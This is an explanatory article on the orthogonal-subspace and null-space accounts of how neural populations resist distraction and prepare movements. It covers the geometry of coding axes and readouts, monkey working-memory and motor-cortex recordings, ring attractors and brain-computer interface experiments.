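# Orthogonal neural subspaces as protection against distraction: the idea, the recordings and the case of artificial networks

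## Population activity, readouts and null spaces

In systems neuroscience, the orthogonal-subspace account of distraction is a proposal about how a group of neurons can carry two kinds of information at once without one disturbing the other. When a monkey has to remember where a light flashed and a picture appears during the wait, the same cells in its prefrontal cortex may respond to both. The picture is a distractor, a stimulus or feature that the animal perceives but must not use for its response. On this account, the memory survives because the light and the picture change the population's activity in perpendicular, or orthogonal, directions, so a circuit that picks up changes only along the light's direction is unaffected by the picture.

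Much of the idea's present form comes from work on movement. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, used it to explain how motor cortex can prepare a reach while the arm stays still. *Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory* applies the idea to memory, where an item set aside for later could be held in activity patterns that do not affect the readout of the item in current use. Researchers now look for the same arrangement in monkey recordings, human brain scans and artificial neural networks. Most of the geometry behind this work can be explained with two neurons.

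### Firing rates, state space and coding axes

An electrode near a neuron records brief voltage pulses, called spikes. As Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) describe in *The geometry of cognition*, researchers usually assign the spikes to individual cells, smooth them over time and average over repeats of the same condition, which gives each cell a firing rate in spikes per second. If neuron A fires at 20 spikes per second and neuron B at 10, the pair can be plotted as the point (20, 10) on a graph with A's rate on one axis and B's on the other. A hundred neurons need a hundred axes, which can't be drawn, but the arithmetic is the same. This space, with one axis per neuron, is called the state space. The activity of the population at any moment is a single point in it, and the point moves over the course of a trial.

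A coding axis is the direction in which the point moves when one variable changes. To find it, an analyst typically fits each neuron's rate as a weighted sum of the task variables, such as the colour of a stimulus and the animal's choice, and collects every neuron's weight for one variable. If a change in colour raises neuron A's rate by 3 spikes per second and lowers neuron B's by 4, the coding axis for colour is (3, −4). Dividing it by its length gives (0.6, −0.8), an axis of length one. Some variables need more than one direction, and a remembered location that can lie anywhere on a circle usually needs at least a plane. A subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set that passes through the origin of state space. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

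Bayones and colleagues warn that a right angle between two principal components from the same analysis is not a finding, because principal component analysis, the most common way of summarising population activity, always produces perpendicular axes. Regression doesn't impose this constraint, so a right angle between two regression axes does carry information about the neurons.

A neuron rarely responds to only one variable. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, described single cells in prefrontal cortex that respond to combinations of task variables, which is called mixed selectivity. The mixing can be linear, with each variable adding its own fixed amount to the firing rate, or nonlinear, as in a cell that fires for red squares but not for other red shapes or squares of other colors.

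The angle between coding axes depends on how individual neurons mix variables. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, analysed 929 neurons from five reward-related brain areas in macaques. The animals chose between two gambles shown one after the other on opposite sides of a screen. If position only added a constant to each cell's firing rate, the coding axis for value would point the same way for both sides. But for 10 to 19 percent of the cells, depending on the area, the best model had position changing the response to value itself. Across the population, this tilts the two value axes away from each other.

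The proposal is interesting because it does not require one set of cells to respond only to the target and another only to the distractor, a division that would by itself make the two codes orthogonal. *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* reports that right-arm and left-arm signals occupy separate dimensions of the population response, although individual cells carry both. Bayones and colleagues review a similar case in the secondary somatosensory cortex, an area that processes touch, where nearly orthogonal codes come from cells whose response profiles vary gradually and do not form distinct types.

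### Readouts and their null spaces

A downstream neuron receives inputs through synapses of different strengths. The simplest description of what it takes from a population is a weighted sum, which *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* writes as

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x₁ to xₙ are the activities of the neurons and w₁ to wₙ the weights. This sum is a linear readout. The word also covers the sum that an analyst's decoder computes from recorded activity. Dupret, Fusi and Panzeri (2025), in *Neural population activity for memory*, keep the two apart. What a well-trained algorithm can extract from a population sets the accuracy of the representation, whereas its readability depends on what the receiving neurons can actually use. They count linear decoding among the operations simple enough for neurons to perform, which is the main excuse for working with linear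 readouts.

A readout that adds the firing rates of cells A and B with equal weights gives 30 at the point (20, 10). If A rises by 5 and B falls by 5, the point moves to (25, 5), but the readout stays at 30 because the two changes cancel. An experimenter recording from either cell would report a clear response, even though nothing has changed downstream. If both cells rise by 5 instead, the readout goes to 40. Directions that leave the readout unchanged are called output-null, and directions that alter it are called output-potent. Together, the output-null directions form the readout's null space.

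In most experiments nobody knows the real weights. A brain-computer interface is the exception, since there the experimenters choose them. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, a fixed matrix B converts a ten-dimensional summary of neural activity, x, into the two-dimensional velocity of a cursor. For any pattern y in the null space of B,

B(x + y) = Bx

so adding y leaves the cursor's velocity exactly as it was. Two of the ten dimensions determine the velocity, and the other eight are free. More generally, as *Advancing brain-machine interfaces* points out, n neurons that control d outputs leave a null space of n − d dimensions. A hundred neurons that control two outputs leave 98. If each neuron adds its own independent noise, of equal size, 98 percent of the variance of that noise falls where the outputs do not register it.

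A large null space requires no special wiring, because it results from having many neurons and few outputs. Much of any activity will fall in it by default, so protection is best measured by how much of the distractor's effect remains outside it.

### How much of a distractor leaks through

Interference here means that other information in the same population changes the stored or reported task information. Let w be the weights of a linear readout and d the direction in which a distractor moves the population, both scaled to length one. If the distractor moves the population one unit along d, the readout changes by w·d, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors neuron by neuron and adding up the products. Because both vectors have length one, w·d equals the cosine of the angle between them.

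The obvious place to put the readout is along the task's own coding axis, t, where it collects the most task signal. The fraction of the distractor's movement that then appears in the readout, as if it were task information, is the cosine of the angle between the task code and the distractor code: 0 at 90 degrees, 0.17 at 80 degrees and 0.5 at 60 degrees. The resulting shift in the readout also scales with the strength of the distractor. At 80 degrees, a distractor that moves the population six times as far as the task variable does will shift the readout by about as much as the task variable itself, so a nearly orthogonal code protects well only against weak distractors.

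Orthogonality is thus sufficient to keep a distractor out of a readout along the task axis, but it is not necessary if the readout can use a different axis. If, in the two-neuron example, the remembered item raises A and B equally and the distractor raises only A, the two coding axes are 45 degrees apart. A readout that adds the two rates picks up the distractor, but one that uses only B recovers the memory without it, because the distractor does not change B.

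The same method works with any number of neurons. The readout weights are what remains of the task axis after subtracting the part that lies along d. The leak is then exactly 0 at any angle, unless the two axes are collinear, in which case nothing remains. If the distractor occupies a whole subspace, the readout has to be perpendicular to all of it, and the method fails only when the task axis lies inside that subspace. After rescaling to length one, the readout retains a fraction of the task signal equal to the sine of the angle between the axes, which is 0.87 at 60 degrees and 0.5 at 30.

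| Angle between task and distractor codes | Leak, with the readout along the task axis | Signal kept, with the readout perpendicular to the distractor | Repeats needed to match the precision at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 33 |

The loss of signal matters only because neurons are noisy. If every neuron has independent noise with standard deviation σ, a readout of length one has noise σ in any direction, so halving the signal halves the signal-to-noise ratio, and it takes four times as many repeats to compensate. Johnston and colleagues derive the corresponding result for a decoder that recovers two variables at once. Without noise, the decoder recovers both perfectly unless the angle θ between their codes is 0 or 180 degrees. With noise, the summed variance of its two estimates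 is 2σ²/sin²θ, which is 2σ² at 90 degrees, about 2.7σ² at 60 and 8σ² at 30, and grows without limit as θ approaches 0.

Orthogonality therefore improves the signal relative to noise, and most of that gain is already present at 60 degrees. The formula assumes that noise is the same size in every direction, which may not be true of real populations. Dupret and colleagues note that the noise that limits retrieval lies along the line connecting one memory's pattern to another's, so two pairs of codes at the same angle can differ considerably in how easily they are confused.

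### Three claims that the evidence must separate

Papers make three claims about such codes. The first is that they are orthogonal, the second is that their orthogonality shields the task from the distractor, and the third is that the brain, or an artificial network, arranges them this way to provide that shielding. Papers often move from the first claim to the third within a sentence or two. *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain* calls an orthogonal relationship "the ideal form to minimize possible interference" and then measures the angle between decision and stimulus subspaces to find out how the brain reduces the overlap. The verb in the title *The human posterior parietal cortices orthogonalize the representation of different streams* implies a purpose, although the analysis yields a set of angles between patterns in brain scans.

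Whether two codes are orthogonal has to be measured, and sometimes they are not. *Diverse neuronal activity patterns contribute to the control of distraction*, for example, reports that the locations of a target and a conspicuous distractor are not encoded in orthogonal subspaces.

Shielding is harder to establish, since it depends on the readout as well as on the two codes. Lebedev (2017), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, a commentary on the motor cortex work, objected that weights fitted by regression may be unrelated to real connections. Cortical and muscle activity can rise and fall together because both follow a common input, and a regression will still assign weights to the cortical cells. The readout also need not lie where activity is largest. *Aligned and oblique dynamics* describes networks that produce the same output in two ways, one with readout weights inside the main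 directions of activity and another with large weights almost perpendicular to them. A suitably placed readout can exclude a distractor when the codes are 60 or 30 degrees apart, so an animal might resist distraction with codes that are far from orthogonal. Better evidence would be that the animal's errors increase when the angle shrinks, or when activity strays along the readout. Recurrent dynamics complicate this static picture, because connections within a population can carry activity from a null direction into a potent one. Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, found that the best inputs for loading a memory into a recurrent network were nearly orthogonal to the state that later stored it. The direction to protect may therefore be the network's selection vector, the input direction that its own dynamics carry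 into the stored variable.

Neural subspaces could be orthogonal by chance rather than because orthogonality protects against distraction. *Motor cortex signals for each arm* notes that two randomly oriented dimensions in a large population are close to orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in a space of n neurons is typically around 1/√n, or 0.1 for a hundred neurons, which puts the angle within about six degrees of a right angle. Orthogonality could also be a by-product of something else that is useful. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes make information more reliable whatever the task, and nonlinear mixing tends to widen the angle between coding axes whether or not there is a distractor.

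An angle of 90 degrees may also not always be ideal, because when two coding axes overlap, a readout learned for one works, to a degree, for the other. A circuit that has learned to read the value of offers on the left can then partly read value on the right, whereas with fully orthogonal value codes it would have to learn the right side from scratch. In the gambling task of Johnston and colleagues, the value axes for left and right were less aligned than noise alone would explain in all five brain areas. While the offers were being presented, the axes still overlapped significantly in all but the posterior cingulate cortex. In their model, this partial overlap is a compromise, because larger nonlinear differences between the codes reduce the chance of attaching a value to the wrong side but make it harder to apply a value code to a new position. The angle alone can mislead, since mix-ups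 between the two offers in the model depend on the size of the nonlinear differences relative to the noise. Strongly overlapping codes can therefore still be safe if those differences are large enough.

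## Earlier accounts of distraction: persistent activity, attractors and suppression

Before researchers measured angles between population codes, they looked for working memory in single neurons, mostly in prefrontal cortex. Monkeys with damage to the lateral part of this area do badly on delay tasks, in which they must act on something they saw a few seconds earlier. In 1942 Malmo found that such monkeys performed at chance if the lights stayed on during the delay, but almost as well as before surgery if the room was dark. Malmo concluded that the lesion had made them susceptible to interference.

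Since the early 1970s, recordings have found prefrontal cells that fire during the delay, after the stimulus has gone. Riley and Constantinidis (2016), in *Role of Prefrontal Persistent Activity in Working Memory*, describe this persistent activity as the traditional neural correlate of working memory but add that several later findings have cast doubt on it. On the traditional view, an animal remembers an item for as long as the cells that represent it keep firing. A distractor could then disrupt the memory by silencing those cells or exciting cells that represent a different item, and the theory has to explain why it usually does neither.

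### Memory activity that returns after each interruption

Miller, Erickson and Desimone (1996), in *Neural Mechanisms of Visual Working Memory in Prefrontal Cortex of the Macaque*, tested whether delay activity survives new stimuli. Each of two monkeys held a bar and watched pictures appear one at a time for half a second, with one-second gaps. The first picture was the sample, up to four different pictures followed, and the monkey had to release the bar when the sample came back. One monkey also saw trials in which a non-matching picture appeared twice, so it could not simply respond to any repetition. The monkeys had to remember the sample through the intervening pictures, but they also had to compare each picture with it, so the pictures were not pure distractors.

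Of the 145 prefrontal cells studied, 82 fired more during the gaps than before the trial, averaging 16 spikes per second compared with 12. In 40 cells, the firing rate during the gaps depended on which picture had been the sample. These cells fired about 48 percent more after their best sample than after their worst, and the difference persisted in each successive gap. In inferior temporal cortex, a visual area involved in recognising objects, the same group found 25 cells whose firing during the gaps depended on the sample, but their preference was not consistent from one gap to the next. Miller and colleagues point to a parallel in spatial tasks, where delay activity outlasts intervening stimuli in prefrontal cortex but not in posterior parietal cortex.

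The prefrontal signal was weak in any single cell. Choosing the best and worst samples after the fact exaggerates the difference between them, so Miller and colleagues also trained a classifier on half of each cell's data and tested it on the other half, using only gaps that followed at least one intervening picture. It identified which of six samples the animal had seen on 20.8 percent of trials, compared with 16.7 percent by chance. They also measured delay activity only in the last 600 milliseconds of each gap. While a new picture was on the screen, the response to it disrupted the difference in activity between samples, but that difference returned afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that the memory signal was present again after each interruption, but not that it continued undisturbed in the meantime.

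### Suppression and gating

Miller and colleagues thought that prefrontal cortex both stores memories and protects them from distraction. In their "biased competition" model, sustained prefrontal activity feeds back to visual cortex and favours responses to task-relevant stimuli. Other researchers looked for weaker responses to irrelevant stimuli in prefrontal cortex itself.

Suzuki and Gottlieb (2013) found suppression of distractors in a spatial task. Their monkeys remembered the location of a cue, saw a distractor flash somewhere else during the delay, and then had to look towards where the cue had been. *Complementary Roles for Primate Frontal and Parietal Cortex in Guarding Working Memory* (Jacob and Nieder, 2014) summarises the recordings: prefrontal neurons responded strongly to a target in their receptive field and much less to a distractor at the same place, whereas parietal neurons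 represented the distractor fully. When Suzuki and Gottlieb temporarily inactivated each area, the monkeys became much more distractible without prefrontal cortex than without the parietal area. This is causal evidence, which recordings can't provide, that the animals need prefrontal cortex to resist a distractor, but it doesn't show that prefrontal cortex helps by responding weakly to the distractor.

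A gate would have a similar effect one step earlier. Relay cells pass sensory input to the memory cells and are shut off once the memory is in place. In *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits*, Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues simulated a version in which the memory cells themselves inhibit the relay cells, so the first stimulus closes the gate. This works if the target always comes first, but if a distractor can precede it, the circuit needs another signal to open the gate at the right time.

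Both ideas imply that little of the distractor's signal should reach the cells that hold the memory. But *Diverse neuronal activity patterns contribute to the control of distraction* reports that even in tasks that call for suppression, some frontal and parietal neurons respond more to a conspicuous distractor while others respond less.

### The ring attractor

Persistent activity also needs something to sustain it once the stimulus has gone. The usual explanation is recurrent excitation, in which cells that represent the same item excite one another. For a variable that runs around a circle, such as a direction of motion, the standard model is the ring attractor. ("Attractor" means a pattern of activity that the network settles into and returns to after small disturbances.)

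We can picture the cells in a circle, ordered by preferred direction, the direction for which each fires most. Cells with similar preferences excite each other and cells with opposite preferences inhibit each other. In the simplest version, the connection between two cells varies with the cosine of the difference between their preferred directions, so it is most excitatory at 0 degrees, zero at 90 and most inhibitory at 180.

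A cue at 90 degrees excites the cells that prefer directions near 90. These cells excite one another and inhibit cells on the far side of the ring, which produces a bump of activity centred on 90 degrees. The bump's position continues to store the cue's direction after the cue disappears, because each cell in the bump receives enough excitation from its neighbours to keep firing, and inhibition stops the bump from spreading around the ring.

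The ring keeps the bump's shape steady but doesn't fix its position. Because the connections depend only on the differences between neurons' preferred directions, a bump at 100 degrees sustains itself just as well as one at 90. The network needs this property to store any direction, but it also means that nothing pulls the bump back if an input pushes it sideways.

A distractor gives exactly this kind of push, because it enters through the same connections as the cue. Suppose the bump is centred on the cue direction c. In the cosine ring, a cell with preferred direction θ receives recurrent input proportional to A cos(θ − c), and a distractor at direction d adds B cos(θ − d). Two cosines of this kind add up to a single cosine with its peak somewhere between c and d. If Δ is the angle from cue to distractor, the peak moves away from the cue by an angle s, where

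tan s = B sin Δ / (A + B cos Δ)

| Distractor input relative to recurrent input (B/A) | Shift for a distractor 45° away | 90° away | 135° away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9° | 14° | 12° |
| 0.5 | 15° | 27° | 29° |
| 1 | 23° | 45° | 68° |

These are the shifts in total input when the distractor first arrives. If the distractor stays on, the bump starts to move and the recurrent input moves with it, so the bump keeps drifting until it reaches the distractor. A distractor directly opposite the cue gives no sideways push, but if B is larger than A, a new bump at the distractor replaces the old one. Jacob and Nieder cite a computational model by Brunel and Wang (2001) that has the same weakness. Its network keeps only the most recent stimulus if outside stimulation is too strong.

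One remedy is to make the recurrent connections much stronger than the input connections. The cue can still load an empty ring because no bump yet competes with it. Once the bump has formed, the recurrent input overwhelms any later input, as in the top row of the table. But a sufficiently intense distractor will still disrupt the bump.

The table also predicts which distractors would cause errors. If the animal has to choose among eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart, a shift of more than 22.5 degrees leads to the wrong choice. A half-strength distractor would therefore cause an error if it were 135 degrees from the cue, but not if it were 45 degrees away. Zahorodnii and colleagues saw this pattern in artificial recurrent networks that they had trained without distractors to remember a direction. The networks were accurate to within 10 degrees on that task, but when a distractor appeared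 they made far more errors than Suzuki and Gottlieb's monkeys, and more for far distractors than for near ones. The monkeys, by contrast, made more errors when the distractor was near the cue.

This is evidence against the plain cosine ring, but not against attractors in general. If excitation reached only close neighbours, a near distractor might merge with the bump and shift it, while inhibition would suppress a far one. A simulation that included a gate also reproduced the monkeys' errors. The comparison does show that a network can hold a memory well and still have no defence against distraction.

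### A memory that disappears and comes back

Jacob and Nieder expected to find suppression in prefrontal cortex too, but tested a more abstract kind of memory. Two monkeys saw a sample display of one to four items and had to judge, after a delay, whether a test display contained the same number. On 80 percent of trials, another display of one to four items appeared during the delay, and the monkeys had to ignore it. These distractors lowered accuracy from 79 to 71 percent in one animal and from 84 to 67 percent in the other, but both stayed well above chance. Most of the drop came from distractors that differed in number from the sample. When the second display repeated the sample's number, the monkeys were slightly more precise and responded faster than with no second display.

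The researchers recorded 473 neurons in lateral prefrontal cortex and 386 in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), a parietal region with many number-selective cells. They measured how much of the variation in each neuron's firing rate could be attributed to the sample number and how much to the distractor number. In prefrontal cortex, the sample's share, averaged over neurons, dropped from 2.1 percent at the start of the distractor to 0.8 percent just after it ended, while the distractor's share rose to about the sample's earlier peak. During the following delay, sample information recovered until the two numbers were equally well represented.

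Jacob and Nieder found the same amount of distractor information on correct and error trials, in both areas. If prefrontal cortex had to suppress the distractor for the monkey to succeed, there should have been more on error trials. The trials did differ in how far the sample's share recovered in prefrontal cortex after the distractor. It returned to 1.95 percent on correct trials but only 1.1 percent on error trials. Nieder said in the University of Tübingen's *Do not disturb* that "we will have to rethink" the assumption that prefrontal cortex filters out all kinds of distraction.

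A simple attractor can't produce this recovery, because once the bump of activity has moved to the distractor, its earlier position is lost. Some trace of the sample must have survived elsewhere, and VIP is an obvious candidate. In VIP, 144 neurons represented the sample at some point in the trial and only 23 represented the distractor. Sample information there held steady while the distractor was on, and from the first delay onwards it was lower on trials that ended in an error. These results could fit the classical view if the protected store was in parietal cortex, but Jacob and Nieder could not tell whether the recovered signal came from VIP or from the reduced sample information that remained in prefrontal cortex.

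They also suggest why their result differs from Suzuki and Gottlieb's. Numbers drive prefrontal neurons strongly, perhaps strongly enough to overwhelm an attractor there, whereas parietal cortex may do much of the processing of locations and leave prefrontal cortex free to suppress distractors. Their displays also appeared at the centre of gaze, where a monkey can hardly avoid processing them. They conclude that the brain uses different strategies for different tasks. This fits the evidence better than a single filter does, but it doesn't explain what happens when there is no filtering.

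### Decodable distractors and changing preferences

Just before the test display, prefrontal cortex carried the sample and the distractor about equally, yet the monkeys still usually answered according to the sample. Neither a gate nor suppression explains this, because the distractor had already reached prefrontal cortex. A ring attractor with one bump of activity doesn't explain it either, since it can hold only one of the two numbers. Something has to distinguish the relevant number from the irrelevant one within the same area, where 80 of the 209 sample-selective neurons also responded to the distractor. Jacob and Nieder suggested that timing might separate the two. A follow-up paper, *Structuring of Abstract Working Memory Content by Fronto-parietal Synchrony in Primate Cortex* (Jacob, Hähnke and Nieder, 2018), reported that the phase of theta oscillations, a slow brain rhythm, separated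 targets from distractors.

The classical models also assume that each cell's preference stays fixed. In a ring attractor, the connections determine each cell's place on the ring, and a downstream circuit needs the right mapping from cells to directions to read out the remembered direction. Real neurons' preferences often change. Miller and colleagues could compare picture preferences during viewing and during the delay in 14 prefrontal cells, and the two rankings differed substantially in seven of them. In recordings from two macaque experiments, Zahorodnii and colleagues found that some neurons in the medial superior temporal area, which processes visual motion, kept the same preferred direction from the cue into the delay, while others switched to the opposite one. According to the abstract of a 2017 study, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Beats Distraction to Retain Memories*,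 lateral prefrontal cortex carried the remembered information in a different pattern of activity after a distractor, without losing any of it.

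## The null space in motor cortex: preparing a movement without making it

The null-space idea developed from research on how the brain prepares a movement without making it, a problem unrelated to distraction. In a delayed-reach task, a monkey sees a target, waits for a go signal and then reaches. While it waits, neurons in its primary motor cortex (M1) and in dorsal premotor cortex (PMd), a planning area just in front of M1, change their firing according to the coming reach. Both areas project to the spinal cord, yet the arm muscles stay quiet. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, point out that neurons in the brainstem and even the spinal cord are also active during preparation, so preparatory activity gets almost as far as the muscles without causing movement.

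The standard explanation was that preparatory activity is a weak version of the activity that drives the movement, and stays below the threshold for making the muscles contract. Lebedev cites supporting studies going back to 1976. Another possibility is a gate, a group of inhibitory cells that blocks the output until it is time to move. Omnipause neurons in the brainstem do this for saccades, the rapid jumps of the eyes, until signals from the frontal eye fields and the superior colliculus silence them. Nobody has found an equivalent for the arm. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* found no inhibitory cells that behaved like a gate, although it could not exclude a class of cells too rare or too small to record from. It also raised the possibility that the arm needs no gate, because many patterns of activity in one area would have exactly the same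 effect on the next.

### Fitting a readout from cortex to muscle

Kaufman and colleagues tested this possibility with a linear model,

M = WN

where N is the activity of the neurons, M the activity of the arm muscles and W a matrix of weights. They first reduced the neural recordings to six dimensions and the muscle recordings to three. Three outputs take up three of the six neural dimensions, which are the output-potent ones, and the other three are output-null.

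The researchers fitted W only to data from the movement period and then applied it to activity from the waiting period. If they had included the waiting period in the fit, the regression would have favored weights that map preparatory activity to no muscle activity, so a small output would have been expected. Fitting W to movement alone avoids this problem and allows a test of the threshold explanation. If preparatory activity is a weaker version of movement activity, as that explanation holds, it should lie in the same directions, and the potent dimensions should contain the same share of it as of movement activity.

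Kaufman and colleagues summarised the result as a tuning ratio. Tuning is how much the activity differs from one planned reach to another, and the ratio compares tuning in the null dimensions with tuning in the potent ones. A ratio above 1 means that preparation favours the null dimensions. According to Lebedev, activity during the wait lay mostly in the null dimensions, and the fitted weights predicted very little output for that period.

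Preparatory activity therefore largely avoids the potent dimensions, though not completely. Some of the remaining activity in them probably comes from the method. Any error in W mixes the two sets of dimensions, and single-trial noise adds to both. Both effects pull the ratio towards 1. The rest may be real activity that is too weak to move the arm. In that case, most of the preparatory signal would lie in the null space and cancel out, and the remainder would stay below the threshold for movement.

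### Null for one area, potent for another

Kaufman and colleagues also tested the connection from PMd to M1, treating M1's activity as the output in place of the muscles'. Preparatory activity is weaker in M1 than in PMd, and they found that this is largely because much of PMd's preparatory activity lies in the null space, in patterns whose effects on M1 cancel out.

The activity patterns in one brain area that affect another area form a communication subspace. The term comes from work on how sensory areas of cortex pass signals to one another, but the geometry is the same as for muscles. If the receiving area responds to only a few weighted sums of the sending area's activity, patterns perpendicular to those weights do not affect it.

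A pattern is therefore null only with respect to a particular receiver. PMd projects to both M1 and the spinal cord, and a pattern that cancels at M1 may still affect the spinal cord. Suppose M1 responds to the sum of two PMd cells' rates and the spinal cord responds to their difference. If one cell's rate rises by 5 and the other's falls by 5, M1's input stays the same but the spinal cord's changes by 10. To show that a signal can't disturb a behaviour, an experimenter has to test it against every receiver through which it could affect that behaviour.

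### Where the monkey was looking

Lebedev questioned whether preparation stays out of the readout, because an older result appears to show the opposite. Georgopoulos and colleagues had predicted movements with another linear readout, the population vector, which sums one arrow per neuron, each pointing in the neuron's preferred direction and scaled by its firing rate. During the delay of a very similar task, the population vector already pointed towards the coming reach. If the activity had been confined to the null space, the sum should have been near zero.

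The two results may conflict less than they seem to. A population vector's direction doesn't depend on its length, so a small leak of preparatory activity into the readout could produce a short vector that still points the right way. Such a leak is possible because Kaufman and colleagues found most, but not all, of the activity in the null space. Lebedev accepts that the size of the potent part in the older data is unclear and suggests running Kaufman and colleagues' analysis on those data.

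The experiments also differed in where the monkeys could look. Kaufman's monkeys had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen during the delay, while Georgopoulos's could look at the target. Eye angle affects firing in both M1 and PMd, and PMd firing also varies with the focus of spatial attention when that is separate from the reach target. The null-space activity Kaufman and colleagues found might therefore reflect the mismatch between where the monkey was looking, what it was attending to and where it was about to reach. Gaze may also have confounded the older experiments. If the monkeys looked at the target both before and during the reach, an eye signal could have kept the population vector pointing at it throughout. Lebedev proposes requiring fixation during the reach as well, so that any eye-related activity is the same in both periods.

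Lebedev doubts the weights themselves, because a regression can assign them to cells with no real connection to the muscles. Such a fit may not hold in a new situation. Decoders often fail when the task changes, and one trained on walking forwards typically does not work for walking backwards. The small predicted output during the wait could then mean only that the fit does not carry over to the wait. This explains the low activity in the potent dimensions more easily than the large amount of organised activity in the null ones, which Lebedev also finds surprising.

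### Experiments in which the readout is known

In a brain-computer interface, the weights that map neural activity to movement are known, because the experimenter sets them. Stavisky, Kao and colleagues (2017) used one in *Motor Cortical Visuomotor Feedback Activity Is Initially Isolated from Downstream Targets* to study what happens when a monkey sees that a movement has gone off course. Motor cortex responds to this visual feedback, but at first only in output-null dimensions. The response enters the output-potent dimensions later, when the monkey corrects the movement.

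This moves the idea a step closer to distraction, since the signal comes in through the eyes while the same population is driving a movement. The early isolation is partly what we would expect by default, and Stavisky and colleagues name the large size of the circuit's null space as one of the things that makes it possible. The timing is more informative because the feedback strongly reaches the output-potent dimensions once the correction is under way, so the signal does not always miss the readout.

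In *A vector calculus for neural computation in the cerebellum*, Fakharian, Shoup and colleagues (2025) also measured the effect of individual cells, recording from Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, in marmosets. They used spike-triggered averaging, which aligns the record of eye position with each spike of a cell and averages the result, so that movements unrelated to the spike cancel out. Each cell had its own vector, a direction in which its spikes displaced the eyes, and when two cells fired together, their vectors added.

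Because the cells' effects add together, a cell might fire during a movement that it seems to work against. If one cell pushes the eyes up and to the right and another pushes them down and to the right, a spike from each moves the eyes straight to the right. Fakharian and colleagues found that Purkinje cells fired during all saccades, including those that did not line up with a cell's own vector, and that the contributions perpendicular to the intended movement cancelled across the population. This is the most direct evidence that neurons' effects on behaviour cancel in the way the null-space account requires, although it comes from eye movements in progress and not from a delay before a reach.

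### How free the null activity is

Knowing the readout also lets researchers study what the brain does with the dimensions that do not affect the output. In the cursor task of *Constraints on neural redundancy*, two of ten dimensions set the cursor's velocity, and the task does not restrict how the neural population uses the other eight.

Three monkeys controlled the cursor with 85 to 94 neural units in M1. In each experiment they used one mapping from activity to cursor and then learned another, which made different dimensions potent. The researchers tried to predict the distribution of output-null activity under the second mapping from the activity recorded under the first. They based their predictions on several assumptions about how the brain chooses among patterns that move the cursor identically. An error of 0 percent means the predicted and observed distributions match perfectly, and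 100 percent means they don't match at all.

| Assumption about output-null activity | Average error |
|---|---|
| The monkey uses as few spikes as possible | 73.2% |
| Every value within the neurons' normal range is equally likely | 56.6% |
| Activity stays as close as possible to one baseline pattern | 30.9% |
| Activity varies as it did under the first mapping, whatever the cursor is doing now | 23.8% |
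| The monkey reuses its old pattern for the same cursor movement and corrects only the potent part | 17.4% |
| Each potent pattern comes with the null activity that accompanied it under the first mapping | 13.4% |

With the amount of data available, even a correct assumption would have given an error of about 6.7 percent. The last assumption in the table, that null activity depends on potent activity, did best in 41 of 42 sessions. The researchers then looked at dimensions that had moved the cursor under the first mapping but no longer did so under the second. The variance of activity in these dimensions fell slightly. It should have grown if the monkeys had stopped controlling that activity, and collapsed if they had avoided unnecessary spikes.

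The coupling doesn't let null activity move the cursor, because the mapping is fixed, but it does limit the use of the null space for other work. If the task's own activity largely determines what happens in the eight null dimensions, fewer than eight are available in practice. A signal that has to stay in the null space may also need patterns that the circuit rarely produces on their own. However, the monkeys had only one session to get used to each new mapping, and longer practice might loosen the coupling.

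Studies of learning do find changes in the null dimensions. Darlington and Lisberger cite work in which output-null dimensions in PMd play a role in short-term adaptation to a force field, in which a robotic arm pushes the hand sideways as it reaches. Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022), in *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, trained monkeys in a field that required new muscle forces in only some reach directions. In the subspace that predicted the force of the hand, preparatory activity changed along with the monkeys' behaviour. It also shifted along a dimension orthogonal to that subspace, and this shift was the same for all reach directions, including those that needed no new forces. Such a shift can hold information about what the monkey has learned without altering the force of the next reach.

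### Separate subspaces for preparation and movement

Preparatory activity can be output-null, meaning that it does not drive the muscles, and still share dimensions with movement activity. Suppose a population's activity has three dimensions, movement uses the first two, and the muscles respond only to the first. Preparatory activity along the second dimension is output-null but lies within the movement subspace. Activity along the third is both output-null and orthogonal to all movement activity. The arm areas are closer to this last case. Darlington and Lisberger summarise later recordings from M1 and PMd in which preparatory and movement-related responses occupy orthogonal dimensions. Researchers quantify this separation with an alignment index.

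This finding is stronger than the tuning ratio in one respect. If preparation is perpendicular to the whole movement subspace, it is null for any readout whose weights lie in that subspace, so the result no longer depends on estimating W exactly. But the real weights could also extend outside the movement subspace. Data from the movement period can't rule that out, because activity during movement doesn't vary along those directions. The evidence has to come from the muscles staying quiet during preparation.

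Orthogonal subspaces can still exchange information. Let p be activity in a preparatory dimension and m activity in a movement dimension. If the circuit's dynamics add g·p to m at each moment, then p has no effect on m while g is zero, and it sets the starting value of m as soon as g becomes nonzero. On the leading account of motor preparation, the prepared state likewise serves as an initial condition from which the activity for a particular reach develops. The null space explains how a plan can be held without causing movement, but it doesn't explain what changes g, and that may require some form of gate. The switch from preparation to movement comes with a large change in M1 and PMd activity that is nearly identical for every reach, which would fit a trigger that sets the timing of the movement while the plan determines which movement is made.

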